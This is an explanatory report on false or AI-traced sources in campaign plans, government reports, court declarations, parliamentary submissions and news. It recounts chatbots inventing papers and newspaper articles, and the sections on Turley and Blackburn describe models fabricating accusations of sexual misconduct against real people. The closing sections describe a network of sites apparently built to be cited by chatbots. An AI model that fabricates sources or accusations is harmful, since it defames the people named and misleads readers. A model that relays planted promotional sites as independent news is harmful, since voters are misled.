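In April 2025 the campaign of Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York State and the front-runner in the Democratic primary for mayor of New York City, released a 29-page housing plan. The local news site Hell Gate, in *Andrew Cuomo Used ChatGPT for His Housing Plan*, reported that page 28 contained several nonsensical sentences and a heading with the word "Bbjectively". A footnote on the next page included a web address ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a trace of ChatGPT.

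The footnote leads to a real article, Gothamist's *Here's what NYC's mayoral candidates say about freezing the rent* (2024). Cuomo's campaign cited it for the claim that the Rent Guidelines Board, which sets the permitted increases for about a million rent-stabilized apartments, had frozen rents only three times, always under Mayor Bill de Blasio. The article confirms this and also contains the plan's figure of roughly 3% for average yearly increases under Mayor Eric Adams.

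If anything, the plan follows the Gothamist article too closely. It repeats the words "has only voted to freeze rents three times in its history" without quotation marks. The trace cannot show whether the writer took them from the article or from a ChatGPT answer that had repeated them.

The trace suggests that ChatGPT found the article through web search, which would explain why the address works. It is not evidence that ChatGPT wrote the plan, though many critics assumed it was.

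The campaign added to the suspicion by changing its answers. Its spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, first told Hell Gate that he did not know whether a chatbot had written the plan. Later that night he said voice recognition software had garbled the passage, and the next morning he said the staff member responsible denied using AI to generate any text. The campaign then identified the writer as Paul Francis, a policy adviser. Francis, who has one arm, told the *New York Times* that he dictates his work and sometimes misses errors when he proofreads. He acknowledged using ChatGPT for research.

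The garbled sentences fit this account better than the possibility that ChatGPT wrote the page, since language models rarely make such mistakes. Hell Gate also asked ChatGPT whether it had written the page and got the reply that a human probably had. That reply is weak evidence, because the model has no record of what it has written for other people.

Francis argued that the link to Gothamist showed that he always checked ChatGPT's citations. However, the footnote would be the same whether he had checked the link or pasted it without opening it.

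Text near a sound citation can still be wrong. Just after the passage that relied on Gothamist, the original plan claimed that several candidates had called for a "rent increase", but Gothamist had reported that three of them wanted a freeze. The corrected version, *Addressing New York's Housing Crisis* from Andrew Cuomo's campaign, changed "increase" to "freeze" but kept the ChatGPT tag.

The corrected plan still has a different kind of citation error. It attributes a figure on new apartments to New York University's Furman Center, but the footnote leads to a city survey of housing vacancies. The same footnote number appears soon afterwards beside vacancy rates that do come from the survey, so the error is most likely a numbering mistake. That footnote has no ChatGPT trace, so a reader who checked only citations with traces would have missed the error and examined a sound citation instead.

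### What the footnote cost Cuomo

The source was genuine, but its ChatGPT tag was enough to hurt the launch of Cuomo's housing plan. PoliticsNY's *Democratic rivals pile on Cuomo for citing ChatGPT* (2025) describes attacks from several other candidates on the Monday after the release. Audacy reported that Adrienne Adams, the speaker of the City Council, contrasted her housing record with a rival who had "asked ChatGPT what his housing policy should be". The trade publication The Real Deal, in *Picking apart Cuomo's ChatGPT-powered housing plan* (2025), noted that much of the reporting had been about the citation, and criticized the plan for describing many problems but offering few solutions.

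When Cuomo presented another housing plan that October, City & State's *Cuomo's housing pitch* (2025) still joked about the earlier one, opening with the remark that the new plan had no footnotes revealing a chatbot's help.

By then Cuomo had lost the Democratic primary to Zohran Mamdani and was running as an independent. There is no evidence that the footnote contributed to the defeat. Mamdani had made a rent freeze central to his campaign, and Phenomenal World (2025) credits tenants with his victory.

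### AI text in the 2026 campaigns

Similar slips in 2026 have revealed the use of AI, but not false sources. Before the May primary for a congressional seat in Philadelphia, Ala Stanford's campaign answered a questionnaire from 5th Square, a political action committee that promotes housing and public transit. One answer ended with an offer to make adjustments and a note that Claude's election information might be out of date. A senior adviser said he had written the answers himself and used Claude to shorten that one, Walsh reported in *Ala Stanford's congressional campaign used AI to respond to a candidate questionnaire*.

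A rival's campaign used the mistake against the candidate, and the committee's chairman wondered whether anyone had reread the text to check that it reflected the candidate's beliefs. Nobody reported an invented source or quotation in Stanford's answers, so the case is more like Cuomo's than Bilal's.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also used AI to fabricate video. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm that used a fabricated clip of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, speaking to the camera. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, found that AI-made attacks on opponents were not uncommon and that state laws had failed to ensure disclosure. A fake recording can mislead voters much as a fake article can, but voters have no citation to look up.

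AI-written text is common enough in politics that more false sources could easily be circulating. *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an October *New York Times* report that campaigns short of money had rapidly adopted AI tools, often without the candidates discussing it publicly.

For Route Fifty's *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026), reporters used the detection tool Pangram to check opinion articles by New York politicians that three news outlets had published since May 1. The tool flagged AI-generated text in 28 articles and classified 26 as entirely human. Nine politicians confirmed that they or a co-author had used AI, in a total of ten articles, while four denied it and five were not sure. Pangram estimates whether a machine wrote a passage but does not test whether the sources in it exist.

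### How cases come to light

Bilal's headlines were attributed to outlets that were still in business and willing to search their archives. One of those outlets was already investigating her. Cuomo's footnote and Stanford's questionnaire answer contained traces that any attentive reader could spot. A fabricated source would have a good chance of going unnoticed if it had no visible trace, was attributed to a newspaper that had since closed, and appeared in a race that no reporter was following.

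The Philadelphia case shows that a campaign can publish dozens of fabricated sources, but not how often campaigns do so. One known case suggests that there are about two such pages if reporters expose half of them, and about a hundred if they expose one in a hundred. The reporting on these campaigns does not indicate which estimate is closer to the truth.

To produce a usable estimate, researchers would need to take a random sample of candidates' websites and leaflets and search for every source cited in them, including those that don't look suspicious. They would also need to save web pages while they are still online. Bilal's page, for example, was gone within hours of the first news report.

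## Cases from government reports and submissions to parliament

More people usually work on a government report than on a candidate's web page, but false sources have appeared in both. Governments often publish a corrected version, and comparing it with the original shows what happened to a claim after its source was found not to exist.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On May 22, 2025, a US commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic disease in children, known as the MAHA report after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again." A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of its citations were wrong. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, states that four of these citations were to papers that do not exist. The other three were to real papers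 whose findings the report misstated.

One of the fabricated papers was cited as an article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, a real medical journal. Any one of three checks would have exposed the citation. A search for the title finds nothing, the digital identifier leads to an error page, and the volume and issue lead to a different article by other authors.

Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not affect the substance of the report. She referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not answer PolitiFact. The news site iAfrica reported that a revised version appeared a few hours later. It replaced the fabricated sources with real ones and changed some of the claims.

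| Claim in the first version, with a fabricated source | Revised version |
|---|---|
| About 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Cites a 2024 report from KFF, a health research organization, which gives 21% and 17% |
| Antidepressant advertising used vague lists of symptoms and led parents to make inappropriate requests for the drugs | Says people believe advertising encourages adolescents' use of psychiatric drugs, and cites a 2006 study |
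| Doctors overprescribe in an estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases | Gives no figures, and says there is evidence of overprescribing of one type of drug |

The figures on anxiety and depression support part of Leavitt's defense, because a real source with similar numbers existed. But correcting citation formatting would not have required deleting the asthma figures or rewriting the claim about advertising. The 2006 study is also weak support for a statement about today's teenagers, because its data run from 1994 to 2001, before they were born.

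The asthma citation named Harold Farber, a real specialist in children's lungs, as first author. Farber told NOTUS that the claim overgeneralized his research. In experiments, ChatGPT often made the same kind of error, attaching a real researcher's name to a paper that did not exist. The *Washington Post* found the string "oaicite" in some of the report's web addresses, which is more direct evidence that ChatGPT was used.

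### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026, the South African government published a draft national AI policy, which it later withdrew. At least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography did not exist, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, cited by iAfrica. Stanford CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* gives the same count but credits the discovery to the press.

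The news site News24 reported that several of the journals were fictitious too. This is unusual, because ChatGPT nearly always placed its fabricated articles in real journals when Walters and Wilder tested it in 2023. Looking up the journals' names would have been enough to expose some of the false sources.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. His explanation was an inference rather than an account from the person who added the sources. The government withdrew the draft in late April. iAfrica describes this as the first time a government had formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations.

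Other organizations corrected their documents and kept them in circulation. In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that academics had alleged fake references and quotations in a study that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department. Deloitte confirmed to the government that generative AI had led to errors in footnotes and the reference list, issued a corrected study and refunded part of its fee. That November the Canadian outlet *The Independent* reported fake citations in a 526-page health care report that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte also corrected and reissued that report.

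The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 reports on security threats contained sources hallucinated by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report, about 5%, were incorrect. Stanford CISAC describes the faulty references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous," so some of the 26 may have been ordinary mistakes or expired links rather than fabricated sources.

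### A school phone resolution in Alaska

In 2024 Alaska's education department posted a draft resolution on cellphones in schools ahead of a state board meeting. The *Alaska Beacon* found that four of its six citations were to studies that did not exist, according to Route Fifty's *A top state official used AI to draft public policy*, which reprints the newspaper's investigation. The journals were real, but the issues cited did not contain the articles. The links opened papers on other subjects, including one titled "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook" in place of a study of phone bans and student performance.

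The department's explanation changed as reporters asked more questions. Its spokesman, Bryan Zadalis, first called many of the sources "placeholders" that staff used while reviewing the final ones. He later said that he had written the draft and that the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had put it into a generative AI tool to look for more sources. Bishop said that she had used AI to create the citations and that the department had posted a first draft by mistake. The article does not name the tool, so it may not have been ChatGPT.

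Bishop also said she noticed the error before the meeting and sent the board correct citations. But the corrected document, which she said the board had voted on, still cited a fictitious 2019 study for the claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher academic achievement. The new reference led to a real study that examined mental health, not academic results, and found no direct correlation between phone use and depression or loneliness.

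The correction therefore replaced a fabricated source with one that does not support the claim. This can happen whenever a writer keeps a claim and looks for a new source to cite for it. In the MAHA report, the revisers changed some of the claims as well as the sources.

Bishop said the mistakes had caused no discernible harm. The resolution only directed the department to write a model policy on phones, and there is no evidence that the false citations changed a vote.

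### An expert declaration on election deepfakes

A Minnesota law restricts the use of deepfakes, realistic fabricated recordings of people, to influence elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged it as a violation of free speech. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with declarations from two experts, including Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation.

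Hancock filed his declaration on November 1, 2024. The plaintiffs' lawyers then accused him of citing fabricated material. He admitted that two of the academic articles he had cited did not exist and that he had given the wrong authors for a third.

The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) reports that Hancock gave GPT-4o some bullet points and asked it to turn them into a short paragraph. He had typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later, and GPT-4o replaced these notes with invented references. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes his explanation that he pasted the result into his declaration and overlooked the references because his reminders were gone.

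If this account is right, ChatGPT can add fabricated sources even when a user asks only for help with wording. A placeholder in the text was enough to prompt them. By replacing it with what looked like a finished citation, the model also removed Hancock's reminder of which references he still had to look up.

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration on January 10, 2025. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*, she accepted that Hancock had not intentionally cited nonexistent articles and called his explanation plausible. She also did not object to using AI for research. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court." She was troubled that he normally used reference software to check citations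 in academic papers but had not done so for the declaration.

Hancock stood by every substantive point. Ellison asked to file a corrected version, but Provinzino refused to consider one. She reasoned that the court could not accept false statements in sworn expert testimony, even if they were innocent mistakes and the points they supported were accurate. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. She admitted the declaration from the other expert, Jevin West of the University of Washington.

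On the day Minnesota lost Hancock's testimony, the court still declined to block the law, for reasons unrelated to the testimony. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by Kohls's lawyers, explains that the court found the law did not cover his videos, which he had labeled as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the decision on February 9, 2026, but that the challenge continues. The appeals court later refused to rehear the matter, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

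### How errors enter the parliamentary record in Australia

In the Minnesota case, opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look up every source. A parliamentary committee that invites public comment may receive hundreds of submissions, and often nobody has the same incentive to check their sources.

iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* describes an early failure in Australia. A committee with members from both houses published a submission that AI had partly written and that made false allegations against a third party. It appears to be a 2023 submission whose authors had used Bard, a Google chatbot. The committee withdrew it only after the accused party complained that the events had never happened.

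Senator Richard Colbeck told a hearing that committee staff had limited capacity to check such material. Richard Pye, the clerk of the Senate, said the submission had "seemed plausible" and raised no obvious warning signs. Publishing the submission also gave its allegations parliamentary privilege, which protects people from lawsuits over what they tell parliament. Pye warned against rejecting AI-assisted submissions outright, since AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to write one.

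Later procedures still relied mainly on objections from those whom a submission criticizes. The Parliament of Australia's page for the *Select Committee on Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy*, a recent Senate inquiry into misinformation, lists the aims of the committee's process: protecting personal details, giving submitters legal protection, offering a right of reply to anyone criticized, and keeping submissions relevant. The list does not include checking sources. A right of reply can expose a false accusation because the accused has a reason to respond, but a made-up study has no author to object to it.

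The same inquiry questioned Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group that campaigns against wind and solar projects, about a submission to the Queensland government. The group opposed the Moonlight Range wind farm, a $1 billion project that the state canceled in 2025. Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah said seven of the submission's 15 references were "completely false," according to RenewEconomy's *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?*. One was a 2018 report on contamination at the Oakey wind farm. Ananda-Rajah said there was no such wind farm and that Queensland had no agency of the kind named as publisher.

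Stephen Nowakowski, the group's vice-president, replied that he had not written the submission and that the question was a distraction. The group later conceded that "minor factual corrections may be necessary" but maintained that its broader claims were accurate. RenewEconomy, a news site that supports renewable energy, reports no admission that AI produced the references.

Ananda-Rajah accused the group of causing the cancellation with false evidence. Nowakowski denied it and credited local opposition. The hearing did not settle the question, because nobody showed that Queensland officials had relied on the false references. Nowakowski also said he knew of no contact from the state government to clarify the doubtful information before it canceled the project.

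The group sent a separate submission to the Senate inquiry. The submission remains listed in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and Additional Information*, along with replies from two parties it had criticized, the researcher Robert Brulle and the Australian Conservation Foundation. Brulle's reply arrived in October 2025 and the foundation's in March 2026. Readers who follow a direct link to the submission may not see these replies.

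Downie (2026) writes in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that AI generated fake content in some of the 247 submissions to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The committee's final report, *The Integrity Gap* (Parliament of Australia, 2026), makes 21 recommendations on matters such as media literacy, research funding and digital platforms. It does not recommend that committees check the references in submissions.

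A 2026 *Guardian* analysis suggests that the problem extends well beyond one inquiry. The newspaper found at least 39 documents submitted to Australian lawmakers that invented references or misreported real research, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). The *Guardian* also found traces of ChatGPT in more than 100 submissions, and committee reports that cited submissions with false references.

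A committee report may repeat a claim from such a submission without repeating the false reference. Its footnote then points to the submission, which is a real document. To discover the problem, a reader would have to open the submission, find the passage and look up the source given there. Each further document that cites the committee report adds another step.

*Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Tasmania's parole board relied on a document citing non-existent legal cases when it barred a woman, who maintains that she was wrongly convicted, from saying so through the media or other people. The board's secretary had prepared the document. The woman's lawyers called the cases likely AI hallucinations. In September 2026, the Supreme Court declared the restrictions invalid. In *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied* (2026), the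 Greens politician Cassy O'Connor treated the use of AI as established, but neither account identifies the tool.

### What a ChatGPT trace shows

The two best-known ChatGPT traces are "oaicite" and "utm_source=chatgpt.com". The first is part of a marker that ChatGPT uses for citations. Its interface normally converts the marker into a clickable link, but users have reported seeing the marker itself in their text. The second is a tracking tag that ChatGPT adds to links so that websites, such as a newspaper's, can count the readers it sends them.

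Publishers have no reason to put either string in their own web addresses. A trace is therefore good evidence that the link or the text around it passed through ChatGPT, but weaker evidence of who used ChatGPT and for what. A writer might have asked ChatGPT for a whole chapter, used it to search for one article, or copied a footnote from a colleague who had used it.

Either string can appear whether or not the source exists. The footnote in Andrew Cuomo's housing plan, for example, had the tracking tag and led to a real article that supported the claim. A source with the tag may even be less likely to be fabricated, because the tag suggests that ChatGPT searched the web.

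The *Guardian*'s figures also fit this reading, since more submissions contained traces than contained references the newspaper identified as false. The comparison is rough, because 39 is a minimum and a submission without a trace can still contain false references. A trace is a better reason to check the source for the claim than to assume the source is fake.

The MAHA report contained traces indicating that someone probably used ChatGPT on the references, as well as fabricated papers with the usual features of a model's inventions. Together, these make ChatGPT a likely source of the errors, but a trace on one citation does not prove where another came from. A missing trace does not rule out ChatGPT either, because a writer can delete one in seconds. False citations can also be found without traces, as in Alaska, where reporters followed the links.

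Australia commissioned a $3.48 million trial of age-verification technology before it banned children under 16 from social media. The *Guardian* found that the trial's report linked to academic articles that do not exist, according to AInauten's *Report supporting Australia’s teen social media ban appears to contain AI hallucinations*. The British-based Age Check Certification Scheme, which wrote the report, admitted using ChatGPT in editing but said that hallucinations did not cause the errors.

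The denial could be true. People mistype addresses, copy faulty references from one another and cite pages that later move. But using ChatGPT only for editing does not rule it out as the cause, as Hancock's declaration illustrates. The best evidence would be drafts from before anyone used ChatGPT. If they contained the same false references, the denial would be convincing. Without drafts, searching for each title can help. Finding a real article at a different address suggests a clerical mistake. A complete and plausible title that appears in no index is much less likely to come from mistyping.

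### What the known cases cannot tell

About 9% of the sources in South Africa's draft policy were false, compared with 47% in the wind farm submission, by Ananda-Rajah's count, and 67% in Alaska's resolution. These percentages cannot be used to estimate how common false sources are in official documents generally, because each document became news because it contained false sources.

The number of known cases is also a poor measure of how common these errors are. Reporters are more likely to examine a controversial health report, or any document with a visible ChatGPT trace, than a routine paper on drainage. Searching for traces finds careless copying, which may not occur in the same documents as fabrication. Unsupported citations are probably the most underreported kind of error, since they take the most work to find.

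AI use is also far more common than the known errors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes members of the US Congress and their staff using chatbots for speeches, news releases, hearing questions and draft amendments. The known cases do not show whether this gap exists because many false sources remain undiscovered, or because most users catch them or never ask for sources.

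A rise in reported cases does not show that official documents are getting worse. More officials may be using AI, but journalists have also learned what to look for, and each scandal gives them a reason to check the next report. Newer models that copy links from search results may fabricate fewer sources per document even as the number of reported cases grows.

A random sample of parliamentary submissions would be easier to check than one of campaign websites, because committees publish submissions in numbered lists and usually keep them online. The sample should include submissions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People made mistakes in references long before then, so a baseline is needed to tell how many of today's errors AI has added.

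## Cases from news-style writing

Most of the false sources in these government documents and submissions imitated academic papers. An invented news article can do a different kind of harm, because it may accuse somebody of a crime and it uses a newspaper's reputation to seem credible. ChatGPT can also mislead readers about politics by citing a real website that only looks like a newspaper.

### Articles the *Guardian* never published

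In early 2023 a researcher asked the *Guardian* about an article that one of its journalists had supposedly written a few years earlier. MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group* reports that the newspaper searched extensively and questioned the journalist before concluding that ChatGPT had made the article up. According to InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*, the chatbot had produced only a reference, without writing a fake article or imitating the newspaper's design.

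Even the journalist found the reference believable. Chris Moran, the *Guardian*'s head of editorial innovation, attributed this to ChatGPT's fluency and the amount of text it was trained on. A model that links a subject to the reporter who usually covers it will tend to invent articles that reporter could have written. Asking the supposed author is therefore a weaker check than searching the archive, especially if the author has written hundreds of articles and forgotten some.

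Searching an archive also takes work. Newspapers change headlines after publication and sometimes take articles down, so staff have to rule out both before they can say that an article never existed. The four outlets named on Rochelle Bilal's campaign page faced the same task. The newspaper does this work because of an error in another company's product, and a reader who trusts the reference may suspect the newspaper of hiding the story.

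Moran wrote that a student soon asked about a second missing article, which had also come from ChatGPT. Futurism expected many more journalists to find their names on invented sources. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a newspaper learns of an invented article only if someone looks for it and writes in.

### The accusation against Jonathan Turley

The same spring, ChatGPT supported a false accusation against a law professor with an invented *Washington Post* article. Eugene Volokh of the University of California, Los Angeles, had asked it whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One named Jonathan Turley, a professor and conservative commentator. It quoted an article supposedly published on March 21, 2018, about a former student's complaint that he had harassed her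 on a law school trip to Alaska.

Turley (2023), in *Defamed by ChatGPT*, replied that he had never taken students on a trip in 35 years of teaching and that nobody had ever accused him of sexual harassment. ChatGPT had also placed him at Georgetown University, where he has never taught, instead of George Washington University, where he works. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) reports that the newspaper could not find the article. It did find one that mentioned Turley, published four days after the supposed date, but that article was about Michael Avenatti, a lawyer and former student of Turley's.

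Volokh judged three of the five answers false because they cited nonexistent articles from the *Post*, the *Miami Herald* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it asked for five cases with a newspaper quotation for each, even if the model hadn't memorized that many. Turley raised political bias as a possible cause but acknowledged that it might not explain this incident. By his account, ChatGPT also appears to have invented accusations against two other law professors, which fits the simpler explanation that the model was filling out a list.

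When *Washington Post* reporters repeated Volokh's request, the free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, repeated the accusation. One of the sources it cited was a real *USA Today* column that contradicted the claim, because in it Turley had denied the accusation. The *Post* concluded that coverage of the first error had apparently led Bing to repeat it. The model may instead have produced the accusation from memory and then attached a page that mentioned the right names.

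By late 2024, ChatGPT was stopping with an error message whenever a user asked about Turley. 404 Media reported the same error for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that this had gone on for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him. He inferred that the company had blocked the names of people about whom ChatGPT had generated false stories. One of his examples, the drama professor David Mayer, fits this poorly, because the trouble Turley describes began when a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list used Mayer's name.

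Blocking a name is a crude remedy because it stops every true statement about the person along with any new accusations. It also does nothing about answers that users have already copied.

The supposed newspaper quotation makes the harm to the accused worse. Volokh told the *Post* that people may believe a false claim because they see what looks like a quotation from a reputable source. Turley knew about the accusation because Volokh had written to him, and he could answer it in a national newspaper. Most people would have neither advantage, since a chatbot's answer normally appears only to the person who asked. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, did find out that ChatGPT had falsely said he had served time in prison for bribery, and he threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation.

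### Marsha Blackburn and Google's Gemma

In October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a similar case involving Gemma, a family of relatively small models that Google releases for software developers. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had generated a false story of misconduct involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, and added links to supposed news articles.

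Blackburn wrote that there had been no such accusation, that the trooper did not exist and that her campaign had taken place in 1998. The links led to error pages and unrelated news articles, so a reader who clicked on them would have had reason to doubt the story.

Volokh's request had pushed ChatGPT to find five cases, but Gemma could have truthfully answered the question about Blackburn with "no." It invented an accusation instead. Its small size may be part of the reason, because smaller models fabricate more references in experiments.

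Google replied that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product or a tool for answering factual questions. It removed the model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, but continued to offer it through its developer interface. The removal made it harder for casual users to ask Gemma factual questions, but it could not affect copies people had already downloaded. Google did not claim to have corrected the model's tendency to invent accusations.

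Blackburn called the answer defamation, not a harmless hallucination, and saw it as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Her case and Turley's cannot establish such a pattern, since both came to light through people who had the means to complain publicly. A fair test would be to ask the same model the same question about many politicians from both parties and count the invented accusations.

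### Invented experts and quotations

False sources in published articles include people as well as documents. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained in a post republished by Techdirt that News-USA Today, a site unconnected with *USA Today*, had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members within two months. One was quoted in an article about police cameras, a subject on which the EFF often comments, and another in an article about an Alabama family whose son had gone missing in Japan.

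The EFF tried to reach the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published an article quoting "Jared Cohen" as the EFF's executive director. No such director exists, although the surname is one letter away from that of Cindy Cohn, who led the EFF for years. The near match resembles those in fabricated references, but the EFF did not establish which software, if any, produced the quotations.

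A quotation has no title or web address to look up, so an invented expert can be harder for a reader to check than an invented article. The supposed employer can quickly confirm whether the expert works there, if someone asks. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California told The Washington Post about a journalist who had used ChatGPT to find people to interview. ChatGPT had suggested her and supplied an article title, a date and quotations, all fake. The journalist contacted her, so she was able to point this out.

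Established newspapers have missed such errors. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist but were attributed to real authors. Other articles in the supplement quoted experts whom reporters could not trace. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI and failing to check the results. The *Philadelphia Inquirer*, which had exposed Bilal's headlines the year before, also ran the supplement. A syndication company, King Features, had supplied it, and neither newspaper's reporters wrote the list, but it appeared under the newspapers' names.

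In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. Shambaugh had written a blog post about the events the article covered. The reporter, Benj Edwards, said he had tried to extract quotations from the post with AI tools, including ChatGPT, but got paraphrases, which he printed as Shambaugh's words. The post was real and easy to access, so catching the error required comparing the quotations with its text.

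Interlochen Public Radio's *Fake News* (2026) describes Prism News, a local outlet in northern Michigan that publishes under nearly 40 bylines, none of them belonging to a human. Its articles may still be accurate, but there is no named reporter whom readers can ask where the information came from.

### Working links to sites posing as local news

On October 30, 2026, four days before the American midterm elections, the public radio network NPR reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly cited websites made to look like local newspapers. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarizes the investigation. Ten of the sites each promoted one Democratic candidate in a competitive House race. They belonged to a network of 37 sites that promoted candidates for other offices too, most of them Democrats.

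NPR wrote 37 questions and put each one once to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers (51%). In 17 of these, it cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and in the other two it cited sites that covered a whole state.

In one test, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* presents itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories NPR found on the site were about McCann.

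A check for dead links would find nothing wrong with this citation, because the link opens the article. The source is real and accurately described. The table compares this citation with three of the earlier cases.

| Answer | What the citation led to | What was wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on a *Guardian* article | Nothing | Fabricated source | Searching the newspaper's archive |
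| Gemma, on Blackburn | Error pages and unrelated articles | Fabricated sources | Opening the links |
| Bing, on Turley | A real column denying the accusation | Unsupported citation | Reading the column |
| ChatGPT, on McCann | A real page promoting McCann | Promotional site presented as a news outlet | Looking at the site's other articles and its owner |

A reader who carefully compares the answer with the cited page, but looks no further, could miss the problem. If the page describes McCann's plan in detail, it supports the statement that he has one. It doesn't support the claim that his plan is the *most* detailed unless it also examines his rivals' plans, and a site with stories about only one candidate is unlikely to do that fairly.

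The main harm is to readers, who mistake one side's material for independent reporting. This can happen even when the articles are accurate. NPR noted that most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. But a ChatGPT user sees a summary and the outlet's name, and may never visit the site and learn that it is partisan. The 10 candidates' opponents may also be harmed if voters hear only about their rivals' plans.

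### Why ChatGPT cited them

The operators seem to have designed the sites for chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny, the sites explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' web crawlers. Many articles consist of questions and answers, and the questions resemble what a user might type into a chatbot. Each site also has a plain-text file that lists its articles for language models. Alisha Ukani, a University of Washington researcher, said most websites lack such a file.

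These features suggest intent, but NPR's test does not show that they caused the citations. A shortage of competing pages might be enough to explain them. Few outlets write about a House candidate's position on a single issue, so a page on that topic could be among the best matches for a search, whoever wrote it. Removing the special file from some sites and leaving it on others would help to separate these explanations.

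The 51% figure applies to the questions NPR asked, not to ChatGPT's answers about elections in general. NPR knew about the network and chose its questions accordingly, and most races have no site of this kind. NPR also asked each question only once, so the exact rate is uncertain. But when the reporters ran a query five more times after OpenAI had responded to their findings, ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time. It described McCann's plan as the most detailed in only some of those answers.

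Gemini cited none of the sites, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also absent from the first page of Google's search results, possibly because Google had already acted. At least one had appeared there in early October, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, and a Google spokesman said the company had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action." OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgments, and that the company acts on problems brought to its attention. It was unclear to NPR what OpenAI had changed.

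Chatbots had done better in an earlier test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR prepared the questions with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard already had fact-checks for those narratives, so the chatbots may have been able to find corrections. The *Beacon*, by contrast, was about five weeks old when NPR tested it, and a friendly article about a candidate's housing or health care plan may contain no falsehood to correct.

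Broader figures on chatbots and elections do not measure this problem separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so it does not measure how often a chatbot chose a bad source.

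### Who runs the sites

NPR could not identify who runs the 37 sites, but it found good evidence that they have a common operator. VisionHeight, the digital security firm that identified the network, and Andreas Sjöstedt of the forensics firm Erebus, who had no part in VisionHeight's research, both collected registration and certificate records. The records show that someone set up all the sites on September 15 and registered all but one of them within eight minutes. VisionHeight also suggested that the operator had used AI to write articles, but it inferred this from the large number that appeared in batches.

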